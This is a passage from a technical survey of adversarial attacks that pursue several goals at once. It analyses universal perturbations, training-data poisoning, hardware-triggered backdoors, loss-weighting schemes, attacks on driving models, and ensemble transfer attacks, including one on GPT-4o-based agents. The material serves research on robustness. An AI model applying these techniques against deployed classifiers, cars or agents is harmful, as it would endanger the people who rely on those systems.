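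where n is the number of different inputs that must each produce their own text, and κ is a constant for each model. The total amount of text, t × n, stays fixed, so an attacker who doubles the number of inputs must halve the length of each text. Fort measured κ on models of various sizes and found that controlling one bit of output took about 16 to 25 bits of input.

On unseen images, however, telling more classes apart appears to be harder than making the model produce longer texts for fewer classes. Averaged over the three models, Li and colleagues' attack succeeded 83% of the time with two targets of ten words each, but only 54% of the time with five targets of four words each, although both add up to twenty words. Li and colleagues suggest that once the model has produced the first wrong word, the following words are easier to control.

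Fort used a stricter measure of success than Li and colleagues, so the choice of measure does not explain the gap. Fort's 100% for 160 images is a joint success rate, while Li and colleagues report an average. If Qwen's successes at nine targets were independent, nine images, one from each class, would all produce the right texts about 0.003% of the time.

A single perturbation can carry ten labels and still work on unseen images. Elsayed and colleagues surrounded small pictures with one large pattern that made ImageNet networks perform a new task. To classify handwritten digits, they matched each of the ten digits to an unrelated ImageNet label, so an animal's name might mean "3". On digits not used to make the pattern, six networks gave the right label 95% to 98% of the time. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy was 59% to 69%.

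Those patterns had much more room because the digits were 28 pixels wide in a 299 × 299 image, which left about 99% of the area for the pattern. The pattern's pixels could also take any value, and handwritten digits are easy to tell apart. The photographs are closer to Li and colleagues' task, and there the drop from about 65% to between 31% and 42% is less dramatic, given a twelfth of the area.

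*Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) argues that adversarial reprogramming and universal perturbations are essentially the same mathematical problem, since both average a loss over many inputs. According to a summary in *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), the 2021 analysis found that success depends on the number of input dimensions and on how well the gradients for different inputs align. Alignment plays the same role here as correlation does in the linear model.

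### Several targets in training-time attacks

Success also falls with the number of targets when attackers alter the training data or the model instead of the input. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) made small changes to some of a network's training images so that the trained network would give a chosen wrong label to a particular, unaltered test image. They tested several targets at once on CIFAR-10. The budget is the share of training images the attacker may alter.

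| Targets | Training images altered | Success per target | Targets hit on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4% | 65% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5% | 44% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 6% | 31% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 4% | 26% | 2.0 |
| 16 | 4% | 18% | 2.9 |

These are average success rates, so compounding does not contribute to the decline. Increasing the number of targets from four to sixteen with the same 4% budget raised the average number of hits only from 2.6 to 2.9.

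Dividing the budget among more targets explains only part of the drop. In the first four rows, the attacker could alter 1% of the training images for each target, yet success fell from 90% to 31%. Geiping and colleagues note that randomly chosen targets have little in common, so changes that help with one do little for another. The search may also have missed better perturbations. With four targets, raising the budget from 4% to 6% lowered success from 65% to 46%, even though the attacker could have left the extra images unaltered. Each setting used only ten random cases, so chance may account for some of these differences.

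In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered a model's weights so that a chosen input would receive different labels on different graphics processors. Processors can add numbers in different orders, which causes tiny rounding differences. These differences can change the label of an input that lies almost exactly on the boundary between two labels. With one target input, the attack succeeded in at least 94% of runs for every pair of processors whose results differed.

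Success fell on all three models tested as the number of inputs grew. It stayed above 50% for up to four inputs, and Möller and colleagues describe larger sets as ineffective. They attribute the decline to potentially conflicting objectives, since the altered model must place every chosen input near a boundary while keeping at least 95% of its original performance. Compounding may also contribute. If a run succeeds only when every input changes its label, a 50% success rate with four inputs would correspond to about 84% for each input on its own.

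## How does weighting the goals change the trade-off?

An attacker who cannot meet every goal can choose which goals to favour. Most attacks do this by giving those goals larger weights in a weighted sum of the losses. Changing the weights affects which perturbation the search finds, but the set of perturbations within the budget stays the same.

### A step that helps one goal and harms another

Suppose the directions of fastest progress on two goals are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1 and their correlation is −0.6, so the goals conflict. A search on the weighted sum moves along

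d = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂

and its progress on each goal is roughly the dot product of that goal's direction with d. With equal weights, d is (0.2, 0.4) and both goals make progress of 0.2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, d is (0.52, 0.24). Goal 1 then makes progress of 0.52, but goal 2 gets −0.12. It loses ground even though it has 30% of the weight.

Goal 2's progress is w₂ − 0.6w₁. Since the weights add up to one, this equals 1 − 1.6w₁, which is negative when w₁ is above 0.625. By symmetry, goal 1's progress is negative when w₁ is below 0.375, so only weights between these two values help both goals. The range narrows as the correlation becomes more negative. At a correlation of −0.1 it runs from 0.09 to 0.91, and at −0.9 only from 0.47 to 0.53. If the correlation is zero or positive, no choice of weights harms either goal.

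Equal weights give the goals equal influence only if their gradients have the same length. If g₂ were ten times as long, it would be (−6, 8), so equal weights would give d = (−2.5, 4) and goal 1 would lose 2.5. To help both goals, the attacker would have to set w₁ between 0.86 and 0.94.

Many attacks with an L∞ budget use only the sign of each entry in d and move every pixel by the same amount. The two combinations above, (0.2, 0.4) and (0.52, 0.24), both have two positive entries, so they produce the same step, which helps both goals. For these attacks, changing the weights has no effect until it flips the sign at some pixel. A real image has so many pixels that most changes will flip a few signs.

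### The Pareto front

The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which the attacker cannot improve one goal without worsening another. A perturbation with losses of 0.3 and 0.5 is not on the front if another within the budget has losses of 0.3 and 0.4. When all the weights are positive, the perturbation with the lowest weighted sum of losses is on the front. However, some points on the front may be unreachable with any choice of weights.

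Suppose there are only three perturbations within the budget, and a goal counts as met when its loss is below 0.7.

| Perturbation | Loss on goal 1 | Loss on goal 2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | w₂ |
| B | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A, B and C are all on the front, but only C meets both goals. Its weighted sum is 0.6 whatever the weights are. The smaller of w₁ and w₂ is at most 0.5, so A or B always has a lower sum and no weights will select C. On a graph of the two losses, C lies in a non-convex part of the front, where the curve is dented. Minimizing a weighted sum amounts to moving a straight line outward from the origin until it touches the front, and the line always touches another point before it reaches C.

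*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* lists this and an erratic response to the weights among the known weaknesses of weighted sums. The response is erratic in the example too, since raising w₁ from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the result from B to A, but raising it further to 0.99 changes nothing.

An attacker can reach C by minimising the worst loss, which is 0.6 for C and 1 for the others. The attacker can also minimise one loss while capping the rest. For example, capping the loss on goal 2 at 0.7 rules out A, and C then has a lower loss on goal 1 than B.

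### Four sets of weights for one patch

Jiang and colleagues tested how weights affect a patch that attacks the detector YOLOv3 and has three goals, one each under blue, green and orange light. They varied only the weights on these three goals and kept a weight of 1 on the loss for normal behaviour without coloured light. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the lowest of the three success rates, which joint success cannot exceed.

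| Weights (orange, green, blue) | Orange goal | Green goal | Blue goal | Upper limit on joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.0% | 30.2% | 76.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.7% | 84.3% | 61.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 33.5% | 85.8% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 71.3% | 65.8% | 45.9% | 45.9% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a goal's success improves as its weight increases, so an attacker can tune the patch to favour some goals. No goal did worse at a higher weight than at a lower one, but success depended on more than the goal's own weight. The blue goal succeeded 15.7% of the time in one row and 45.9% in another, with a weight of 0.2 in both. The orange goal's success was 0.7% in one row and 33.5% in another, also at the same weight. Doubling the green goal's weight from 0.3 to 0.6 raised its success by only 1.5 percentage points.

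Success on a goal must also depend on the weights of the other goals. Between the last two rows, 0.4 of the weight moved from the green goal to the orange one, and success on the blue goal nearly tripled. This would make sense if the blue goal conflicts more with the green goal than with the orange one. With only four sets of weights, though, chance differences between searches could also explain part of the increase.

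No row beats another on all three goals, so each is a different compromise. The last row is the most promising for an attacker who needs every goal, because it has the highest average success (61%) and the highest upper limit on joint success. It gives the most weight to the orange goal, which did badly in the other rows. Jiang and colleagues did not report joint success for this test or include equal weights, so it is unclear whether any of these weightings improved on the default.

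### Balancing two losses by their ratio

Trying out sets of weights by hand gets expensive as goals are added, because each set requires a new search. Adaptive schemes instead change the weights during a single search. For patches triggered by a nearby object, Jiang and colleagues used a simple scheme for two goals. At step t, the search minimises

F₁ + (previous F₂ / previous F₁)^(γ/√t) × F₂

where F₁ is the loss with the trigger present, F₂ is the loss without it, and γ is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. If F₂ was the larger loss at the previous step, its weight rises above 1. If it was the smaller, its weight falls below 1.

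The exponent shrinks over time to stop the weights from oscillating. If γ is 1 and F₂ stays four times as large as F₁, the weight on F₂ falls from 4 at the first step to 2 at the fourth, 1.41 at the sixteenth and 1.15 at the hundredth. The scheme therefore corrects an imbalance strongly at first, but hardly at all if it persists.

The formula also works only if both losses are positive. The loss Jiang and colleagues give for hiding an object from a detector is the negative of another loss, so the formula cannot apply to it as written.

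Jiang and colleagues did not compare this scheme with fixed weights, so its benefit is unknown. The scheme did not make the goals equally successful. When the YOLOv3 patch had to switch between two attack effects, it succeeded about twice as often without the trigger as with it.

### Shifting weight to the worst loss

Min-max weighting, which Wang and colleagues applied to attacks, has no limit on the number of goals. The attacker looks for the perturbation that does best under the least favourable weights:

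minimise over δ, maximise over w:  w₁F₁(δ) + … + w_K F_K(δ) − (γ/2) × ‖w − 1/K‖²

Without the last term, the least favourable weighting would always put all the weight on the goal with the worst loss, so the attacker would be minimising the worst loss. But the weight could then jump from goal to goal. With the conflicting gradients g₁ and g₂, the search might alternate between them, each step undoing part of the previous step's gain.

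The last term, a regulariser, penalises weights for straying from 1/K. A very large γ keeps them equal, and a γ near zero brings back the pure worst case. In between, as long as no weight reaches zero, the maximising weights for a given perturbation are

wᵢ = 1/K + (Fᵢ − average loss) / γ.

For example, suppose γ is 3 and four goals have losses of 1.5, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The average loss is 0.75, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1.

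The algorithm approaches these weights by alternating two updates. It first holds the weights fixed and takes one step of projected gradient descent on the perturbation. It then holds the perturbation fixed and adds β × (Fᵢ − γ(wᵢ − 1/K)) to each weight, where β is a small step size. To make the weights add up to one again, it subtracts the same amount from each and sets any negative weight to zero. With β = 0.02, the first weight update in the example moves the weights from 0.25 each to about 0.265, 0.253, 0.241 and 0.241.

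Wang and colleagues prove that for smooth losses this procedure approaches a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement. Reaching such a point, like satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, does not guarantee that the attack meets its goals.

In their clearest result, one perturbation had to fool four classifiers of handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.2 and 50 steps.

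| Weighting | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 98.95% | 99.93% | 58.90% | 64.97% | 48.17% |
| Min-max | 97.53% | 99.63% | 92.61% | 94.19% | 90.16% |

Attack success fell by less than two points on each of the easy models and rose by about 30 on each of the hard ones, raising the average from 81% to 96%. With equal weights, much of the search had apparently gone toward making models A and B more confident in errors they were already making. The weights adapted during the search. Model D's weight rose to 0.45, then fell to 0.3 once the attack was succeeding against it.

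The gain from weighting was largest at moderate budgets, between 0.15 and 0.25 for the digits. This is expected, since weights matter little when every attack succeeds or none does. The gain also varied with the norm, with joint success rising by 26 percentage points under an L2 budget but only 8 under an L0 budget. Wang and colleagues report most gains as relative percentages, so the rise from 48.17% to 90.16%, which is 42 points, appears as an 87% improvement.

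Min-max weighting helped less when the goals were six versions of one photograph: the original, two flips, a crop and two changes of brightness or contrast. Joint success rose by 4 to 7 points on each of four classifiers, for example from 56.51% to 63.58% on one of them. There was less imbalance to correct. Equal weights had already fooled that classifier on 78% to 92% of the images, depending on the version.

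### When joint success rises and average success falls

Min-max weighting can also raise joint success while lowering average success. For groups of ten photographs on VGG16, switching from equal weights to min-max weighting raised joint success from 22.40% to 30.80% and lowered average success from 85.86% to 79.07%. This is the case described earlier, in which successes were nearly independent under equal weights.

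Min-max weighting caused the attack to fail on more images but in fewer groups, because the failures became more concentrated. With equal weights, the attack failed on about 1,410 of the 10,000 images, spread over 776 groups, or 1.8 failures per failed group. With min-max weighting, it failed on about 2,090 images in 692 groups, or 3.0 per failed group. If successes had still been independent, an average success rate of 79.07% would have given a joint rate of about 10%.

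This is probably because the scheme gives the most weight to the hardest image in each group. Fooling that image completes the group, but if the attack fails on it, the effort is wasted and the attack does worse on the other images in the group. The scheme therefore helps an attacker who needs to fool all ten images and hurts one who wants to fool as many as possible.

The effect of min-max weighting depends on group size. With two images per group, it raised both the joint and the average success rate on all eight classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested. With ten, it still raised every joint rate, but the average usually fell. On GoogLeNet, the average dropped from 59.01% to 45.46%, while the number of groups in which the attack succeeded on every image rose from 4 to 24 out of 1,000. LeNetV2 on photographs was an exception, with the average rising from 72.02% to 82.85% and the joint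 rate from 8.90% to 25.10%.

### Turning effort to goals not yet met

Min-max weighting is based on the size of each goal's loss. Different models produce losses on different scales, so a goal that is already met can have a higher loss than one that is just short of being met. Task-oriented multi-objective optimisation (TA-MOO), proposed in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, instead checks at every step which goals the perturbation meets.

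It builds on Désidéri's 2012 multi-gradient descent algorithm, which chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Unless the shortest combination is zero, a small step along it helps every goal. With g₁ = (1, 0) and the long gradient (−6, 8), the algorithm gives weights of about 0.94 and 0.06 and progress of 0.57 on both goals, whereas equal weights had harmed goal 1.

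However, the algorithm gives more weight to goals with short gradients, whether or not they need it. Across the paper's four robust classifiers of different architectures, the average gradient length was 0.98 for EfficientNet and between 4.29 and 7.35 for the other three. EfficientNet therefore received 53% of the weight on average. The attack fooled EfficientNet on 56% of images but GoogLeNet on only 37%. Joint success was 25.16%, lower than with equal weights.

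In a run with a different loss function, the attack kept raising the loss on EfficientNet after about ten steps, while the loss on the other three models fell. The paper infers that the search had reached the Pareto front and was moving along it, since none of the later outcomes was better than another on every model, but this is also true of many outcomes that are not on the front. If the inference is right, the run illustrates why reaching the front is not enough, because an attack can move along it from perturbations that fool all four models to ones that fool only EfficientNet.

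TA-MOO adds a penalty when it chooses the weights:

λ × [ sum of the squared weights of met goals + (1 − total weight of unmet goals)² / number of unmet goals ]

Suppose an attack has met two of its four goals and each goal has a weight of 0.25. The bracket then equals 0.25, and it drops to zero if all the weight moves to the two unmet goals. The search for the shortest gradient still determines how the weight is split between them. If a met goal is no longer met, its penalty is removed at the next step and its weight can rise again.

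The table compares the methods on the four robust classifiers, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel and 100 steps. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels instead of 10.

| Weighting | CIFAR-10, joint | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, joint | CIFAR-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28.21% | 48.34% | 55.86% | 72.62% |
| Shortest gradient | 25.16% | 44.76% | 58.17% | 73.19% |
| Min-max | 35.75% | 51.56% | 63.70% | 75.44% |
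| TA-MOO | 38.01% | 51.10% | 64.89% | 75.85% |

Both min-max weighting and TA-MOO clearly improve on equal weights, but the difference between them is small and depends on tuning. With λ = 1, TA-MOO's joint success on CIFAR-10 was 29.14%. The paper uses λ = 100, chosen after trying a range of values on this test and one other. TA-MOO took about three times as long per image as equal weighting, and min-max weighting took more than twice as long, although the code was not optimised for speed.

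The paper argues that min-max weighting suffers because loss sizes are not comparable between architectures. It found this problem with two of the three loss functions it tested, but not with the third, the Carlini–Wagner loss. If this problem were the main reason for TA-MOO's advantage, the advantage should be smallest with the Carlini–Wagner loss. With that loss, the advantage was the smallest of the three on CIFAR-100 (0.8 points, against 1.2 and 1.3 with the other losses) but the largest on CIFAR-10 (3.1 points, against 2.3 and 0.6).

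On CIFAR-10, the attack with equal weights fooled each of the four models at nearly the same rate. But on any one image, it might fool two models easily and just miss the other two, which the rates for individual models don't show. TA-MOO sets the weights separately for each image. This raised average success by less than 3 points and joint success by almost 10, mostly because the attack met the goals on the same images more often.

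TA-MOO seems to help because it shifts weight between goals during the search, as it meets them, and not because it finds a better fixed set of weights. In a further test, the shortest-gradient method started from the final weights that TA-MOO had reached on each image, with an update rate so low that they stayed practically fixed. Joint success was 28.65%, barely above the 28.21% for equal weights.

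### When an easy goal gets in the way

An attack can keep working on an easy goal long after meeting it, which leaves less effort for harder goals. The same paper attacked two groups of three ImageNet classifiers, aiming for any wrong label. Both groups contained the same robust ResNet-18 and robust ResNet-50. The third model was another robust ResNet-50 in one group and an undefended one in the other.

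| Third model | Weighting | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Third model fooled | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Equal | 64.22% | 51.72% | 64.38% | 48.58% |
| Robust | TA-MOO | 63.80% | 52.38% | 62.94% | 49.80% |
| Undefended | Equal | 46.98% | 36.28% | 99.78% | 34.24% |
| Undefended | TA-MOO | 61.26% | 51.14% | 99.82% | 49.46% |

With equal weights, replacing a robust model with an undefended one reduced joint success by 14 points, even though the undefended model was very easy to fool. TA-MOO recovered nearly all of that loss, so most of it came from the search rather than from the three goals competing for the perturbation budget. An evaluator who tested only equal weights could have blamed that competition for the drop.

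The effect disappeared when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Replacing the robust model then left joint success with equal weights at about 30%, and TA-MOO gained less than half a percentage point. The form of the loss may explain this. An attack that only pushes a model away from the correct label can increase its loss without limit, so an undefended model can keep dominating the sum. But the loss for reaching a chosen label and its gradient both fall towards zero once the model outputs that label confidently.

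### Where adaptive weights do not help

The TA-MOO paper also reports results for universal perturbations against a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On large groups of images, min-max weighting had a lower average success rate than equal weights.

| Images per group | Equal | Min-max | TA-MOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.52% | 50.13% | 48.00% |
| 8 | 30.34% | 33.68% | 39.31% |
| 12 | 27.41% | 20.46% | 34.96% |
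| 16 | 25.52% | 15.74% | 31.84% |
| 20 | 24.31% | 14.73% | 30.12% |

A larger group is more likely to contain an image for which no perturbation within the budget can fool the model. Min-max weighting then concentrates weight on a goal that cannot be met. TA-MOO also gives more weight to unmet goals, but not specifically to the one with the worst loss, which may be why its success rate fell less.

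When the goals were seven transformations of one image, TA-MOO's results depended on whether the transformations were fixed. With fixed transformations, it raised joint success on CIFAR-10 from 25.98% to 31.10%. When the transformations varied randomly during the search, it reached only 28.26%, compared with 31.47% for equal weights and 33.35% for min-max weighting. The paper attributes this failure to infinite gradients. A version that stored information from earlier steps reached 32.96%, still slightly below min-max weighting.

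Weighting the goals also cannot remove every difference in difficulty between the transformations. With every method, the attack succeeded much more often on the vertically flipped image than on the original. Classifiers rarely see upside-down objects in training, so they may misclassify many of them even without an attack.

### Changing the directions instead of the weights

All of these schemes set how much of each gradient to use. PCGrad, which Tae and Lee used in their attack on a robot arm, instead removes the conflicting part of each gradient. For g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), the altered gradients are (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8). The altered g₁ is perpendicular to the original g₂, so a small step along it no longer harms goal 2. Likewise, a small step along the altered g₂ no longer harms goal 1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, progress on the two goals is 0.45 and 0.19, compared with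 0.52 and −0.12 for the weighted sum of the original gradients.

For two goals, PCGrad removes the harm at any choice of weights, but the conflict still limits progress. With equal weights, PCGrad's combined step is (0.32, 0.64), which points in the same direction as the plain sum's (0.2, 0.4). If the attack always takes steps of a fixed length, the two methods then take the same steps.

PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict, and it made almost no difference to the attack on the four robust classifiers. Joint success was 28.25%, compared with 28.21% for the plain sum. Those models' gradients had average correlations between 0.34 and 0.44, so the problem was uneven effort across the models, not conflict. PCGrad doubled the success rate of Tae and Lee's ten-step attack, where conflict was severe.

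The methods described earlier from *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) and from Liu and colleagues (2026) also treat conflict between goals as a difference in gradient direction. Neither replaces weighting, because a goal with a very long gradient can still dominate after the conflict is removed. An attacker, or an evaluator imitating one, should measure the correlations between the gradients and their lengths before choosing a remedy.

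### Keeping two goals at the same pace

*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient lengths to set the weights. It attacks models that steer and accelerate a car directly from camera images. One perturbation, added to every frame of a recorded drive, had to make the model steer further right and speed up.

The UniAda attack adapts GradNorm, a 2018 method for training one network on several tasks. At each step, it divides each goal's loss by its starting value and compares the result with the average across goals. If the steering loss is at 90% of its starting value and the acceleration loss is at 70%, the average is 80%, and the ratios to that average are 1.125 and 0.875. UniAda raises these ratios to the tenth power, which gives 3.2 and 0.26, and multiplies each by the average length of the weighted gradients to get a target length for each goal's gradient. It then adjusts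 the weights to bring the gradients closer to their target lengths, and rescales the weights to add up to one. The goal whose loss has fallen by a smaller percentage therefore gets more weight, even if that loss is smaller in absolute terms.

The table compares UniAda with a version that keeps the weights equal. The first two models drove in a simulator, and MotionTransformer was tested on real footage, with seven videos in each case. The figures are average changes in the intended direction.

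| Model | Steering, equal | Steering, UniAda | Speed, equal | Speed, UniAda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 22.2° | 29.2° | 21.9 km/h | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | 22.6° | 25.6° | 17.4 km/h | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 3.08° | 3.54° | 1.13 km/h | 11.0 km/h |

UniAda mostly helped the goal that had done poorly under equal weights. On CILRS, that goal was steering, and the small gain in speed was not statistically significant. On MotionTransformer, the goal was speed, and the perturbation with equal weights made the model slow down in three of the seven videos. UniAda was significantly better in 30 of 42 comparisons on single videos, and equal weights were never significantly better.

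Zhang and colleagues did not report how often UniAda met both goals on the same frame, but the separate success rates give upper and lower bounds. At the lowest thresholds, changes of 3.5° in steering and 4.6 km/h in speed, UniAda met the steering goal on 96.3% of CILRS frames and the speed goal on 74.7%, so joint success was between 71.0% and 74.7%. With equal weights, the separate rates were 83.4% and 73.7%, so joint success was between 57.1% and 73.7%. UniAda probably improved joint success, but the ranges overlap slightly.

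Surprisingly, the attack with two goals did better on each goal than an attack aimed at that goal alone. On CILRS, it changed the steering angle by 29.2°, compared with 23.7° for an attack aimed only at steering. It achieved 23.0 km/h on speed, compared with 19.5 km/h for an attack aimed only at speed. The differences on MotionTransformer were smaller but in the same direction.

Adding the speed goal cannot make larger steering errors possible, because an attacker interested only in steering could have used the two-goal perturbation and ignored its effect on speed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two goals complement each other, but they cannot do so in this sense. The steering-only search must have missed a better perturbation within its budget. Part of the reason may be that its loss rewards further error less and less on frames already far off course, so the lowest loss need not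 give the largest average error. The second goal may also have moved the search out of a poor local optimum.

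## Does fooling more models at once always cost success?

Attackers often add models to a search to raise their success. This is consistent with the intersection argument, which is about how many models an attack must fool to count as a success. If the models that decide success stay the same, adding models to the search can raise success, especially on models outside the search.

### One generator for seven classifiers

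Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, trained generators, networks that turn random numbers into universal perturbations. Each perturbation could change a pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They trained a separate generator for each of seven ImageNet classifiers, and one for all seven together, using the sum of their losses. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of 50,000 test photographs whose label the perturbations changed. The middle column is for the generator trained on VGG-19, which had the best average of the seven single-model generators.

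| Classifier | Its own generator | VGG-19's generator | Generator for all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.1% | 67.8% | 83.7% |
| CaffeNet | 96.4% | 67.6% | 86.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.4% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| VGG-16 | 77.6% | 80.6% | 73.7% |
| VGG-19 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 75.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.6% | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.2% | 65.4% | 75.8% |
| Average | 88.0% | 72.6% | 80.1% |

Averaged over the seven classifiers, the shared generator beat the VGG-19 generator by about 7 points, but the VGG-19 generator had trained on only one of them. An attacker who cares about a single classifier does better with the generator trained for it, which beat the shared one by 4 to 11 points on every classifier. Average success fell from 88.0% with the dedicated generators to 80.1% when the seven goals had to share a perturbation, so the goals compete. Some of the fall may come from the training,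 since memory limits forced Mopuri and colleagues to use smaller batches for the shared generator.

The intersection argument is about joint success, which here means fooling all seven classifiers on the same photograph. The paper does not report that rate, but it cannot exceed the lowest rate in each generator's column, which is 73.7% for the shared generator and 65.4% for VGG-19's. The shared generator may well have the higher joint rate. That would not contradict the argument, because both generators have the same seven goals.

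Mopuri and colleagues also trained a generator on four of the classifiers and tested it on the other three. It fooled them 76.4% of the time, compared with 60% to 71% for generators trained on one of the four. The 71% figure, for the generator trained on VGG-16, may be too high, because that generator's rates on the same three classifiers average 64% in the main results. Two of the three test classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, are also closely related to classifiers used in training (VGG-16 and ResNet-50), which probably helped.

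### Why extra models help against an unseen one

A perturbation made on one model transfers if it also fools another. Surrogates are the models an attacker uses to search for the perturbation, and a held-out model is one not used in that search.

The linear model shows how extra surrogates can help. Suppose its assumptions of equal gradient lengths and a single correlation r also cover the held-out model. The attacker moves a fixed L2 distance along the sum of K surrogates' gradients. Progress on each model can then be compared with what the same distance would achieve in an attack on that model alone. For each surrogate, the ratio is

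√( (1 + (K − 1)r) / K ),

which is the inverse of the cost factor derived earlier. For the held-out model, it is r times the cost factor:

r × √( K / (1 + (K − 1)r) ).

At r = 0.2, the two ratios move towards each other as K grows.

| Surrogates | Progress on each surrogate | Progress on a held-out model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
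| 64 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Each model's gradient has a part shared by all the models and a part specific to that model. When the gradients are summed, the shared parts add up in full, while the specific parts add up more slowly because they point in different directions. A perturbation made on one model therefore uses much of its budget on the part specific to that model, and adding models shifts more of the budget to the shared part. Both ratios approach √r, here 0.45, so the gains level off.

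Suppose each model changes its output once its ratio reaches 0.35. The attack then fools every surrogate in all five rows, and with ten or more surrogates it also fools the held-out model. The extra goals do not reduce measured success, although they shrink the margin above 0.35 on each surrogate.

In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat transfer like learning from examples, with models in place of training data. They imagine a large population of models that includes the surrogates and the target. The ideal perturbation would maximize average loss over this population, but the attacker can only raise the average over N surrogates. They define the transferability error as the gap in population loss between the ideal perturbation and the attacker's, and prove an upper limit on it. This limit shrinks roughly as 1/√N if the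 surrogates do not become more dependent on one another as N grows.

An upper limit on the error doesn't guarantee that any particular extra model will help. In the experiments, success against a held-out ResNet-18 rose as the number of small surrogate networks increased to 18. However, the first surrogates were fully connected and the later ones were convolutional, like ResNet-18, so the set became more similar to the target as it grew.

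### From one surrogate to 64

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used random ensembles of 1 to 64 image classifiers as surrogates. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255, aimed for one of five wrong labels, and tested the perturbations on seven held-out classifiers. The success rate on held-out models followed

success = α × log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore added about the same number of percentage points. The slope α depended on the held-out model's architecture, and C varied with the target label and other settings. With few surrogates, success also depended heavily on which ones the draw had picked.

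The logarithmic rule has to fail eventually, because success cannot exceed 100%. When any wrong label counted as success, Liu and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to see the trend, because at larger budgets success reached its ceiling too soon. They prove a convergence result for surrogates drawn independently from a population, but acknowledge that real classifiers trained on the same photographs do not meet this condition. The rule is therefore an observation about these models and does not follow from the theorem.

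They report that plain averaging of gradients works poorly in large ensembles. With 30 surrogates, the averaged gradient shrank almost to zero, which they attribute to conflict between the gradients. Some shrinkage would occur without any conflict, because the average of 30 mutually perpendicular gradients of equal length is 18% as long as each one. Plain averaging still succeeded more often as the ensemble grew, but less often than methods that favour directions on which the surrogates agree.

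Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, found large gains even when they simply averaged the surrogates' scores. They tested the attacks on eight held-out models, four of them with defences, using a perturbation budget of 16/255 and counting any wrong label as a success. The table shows average success on these models for two of the eight attack methods they tried.

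| Surrogates | Basic method (MI) | Stronger method (SSA) |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 at every step | 72.6% | 92.6% |
| 4 of 20, drawn afresh at every step | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| All 20 at every step | 93.2% | 97.7% |

With the basic method, drawing four surrogates at random for each step achieved about three-quarters of the gain from using all 20, with a fifth of the computation. The variety of models used over the whole search seems to matter more than the number used in any one step. The stronger method gained only 5 points from using 20 surrogates because it had little room to improve.

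A similar approach works for universal perturbations. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, drew surrogates from pools of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders, which are networks that match images with text. Transfer to other models improved with pool size, but the attacks with larger pools also used more encoders per step, so pool size alone may not explain the improvement.

Yang and colleagues also measured the correlation between different surrogates' gradients within a step, which averaged only about 0.006. In the linear model, attacking four surrogates with that correlation would make about 1% as much progress on a held-out model as attacking that model directly. This is hard to reconcile with transfer rates above 70%. Larger changes to an image probably affect the models much more similarly than their gradients at a single point suggest.

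### The kind of model matters as well as the number

Adding surrogates helps less when they are all similar to one another but different from the target. In *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023), going from two surrogates to four raised average success by around 20%. But ensembles made only of convolutional networks transferred poorly to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. Ensembles made mostly of transformers still transferred well to convolutional networks. The benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) also found that ensemble attacks performed consistently well on convolutional networks but less predictably on transformers.

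*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) attacked agents that read images and found that adding surrogates beyond the second helped little. On GPT-4o, a held-out commercial model, success was 13% or 16% with one surrogate, 41% with two, 43% with three and 45% with four. Under Liu and colleagues' logarithmic rule, going from two surrogates to four would have added about 26 points, as much as going from one to two, but it added only 4. The paper suggests that the first two surrogates covered most of what CLIP-based models have in common. The rates are rounded and come from one small comparison, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact size of the gains.

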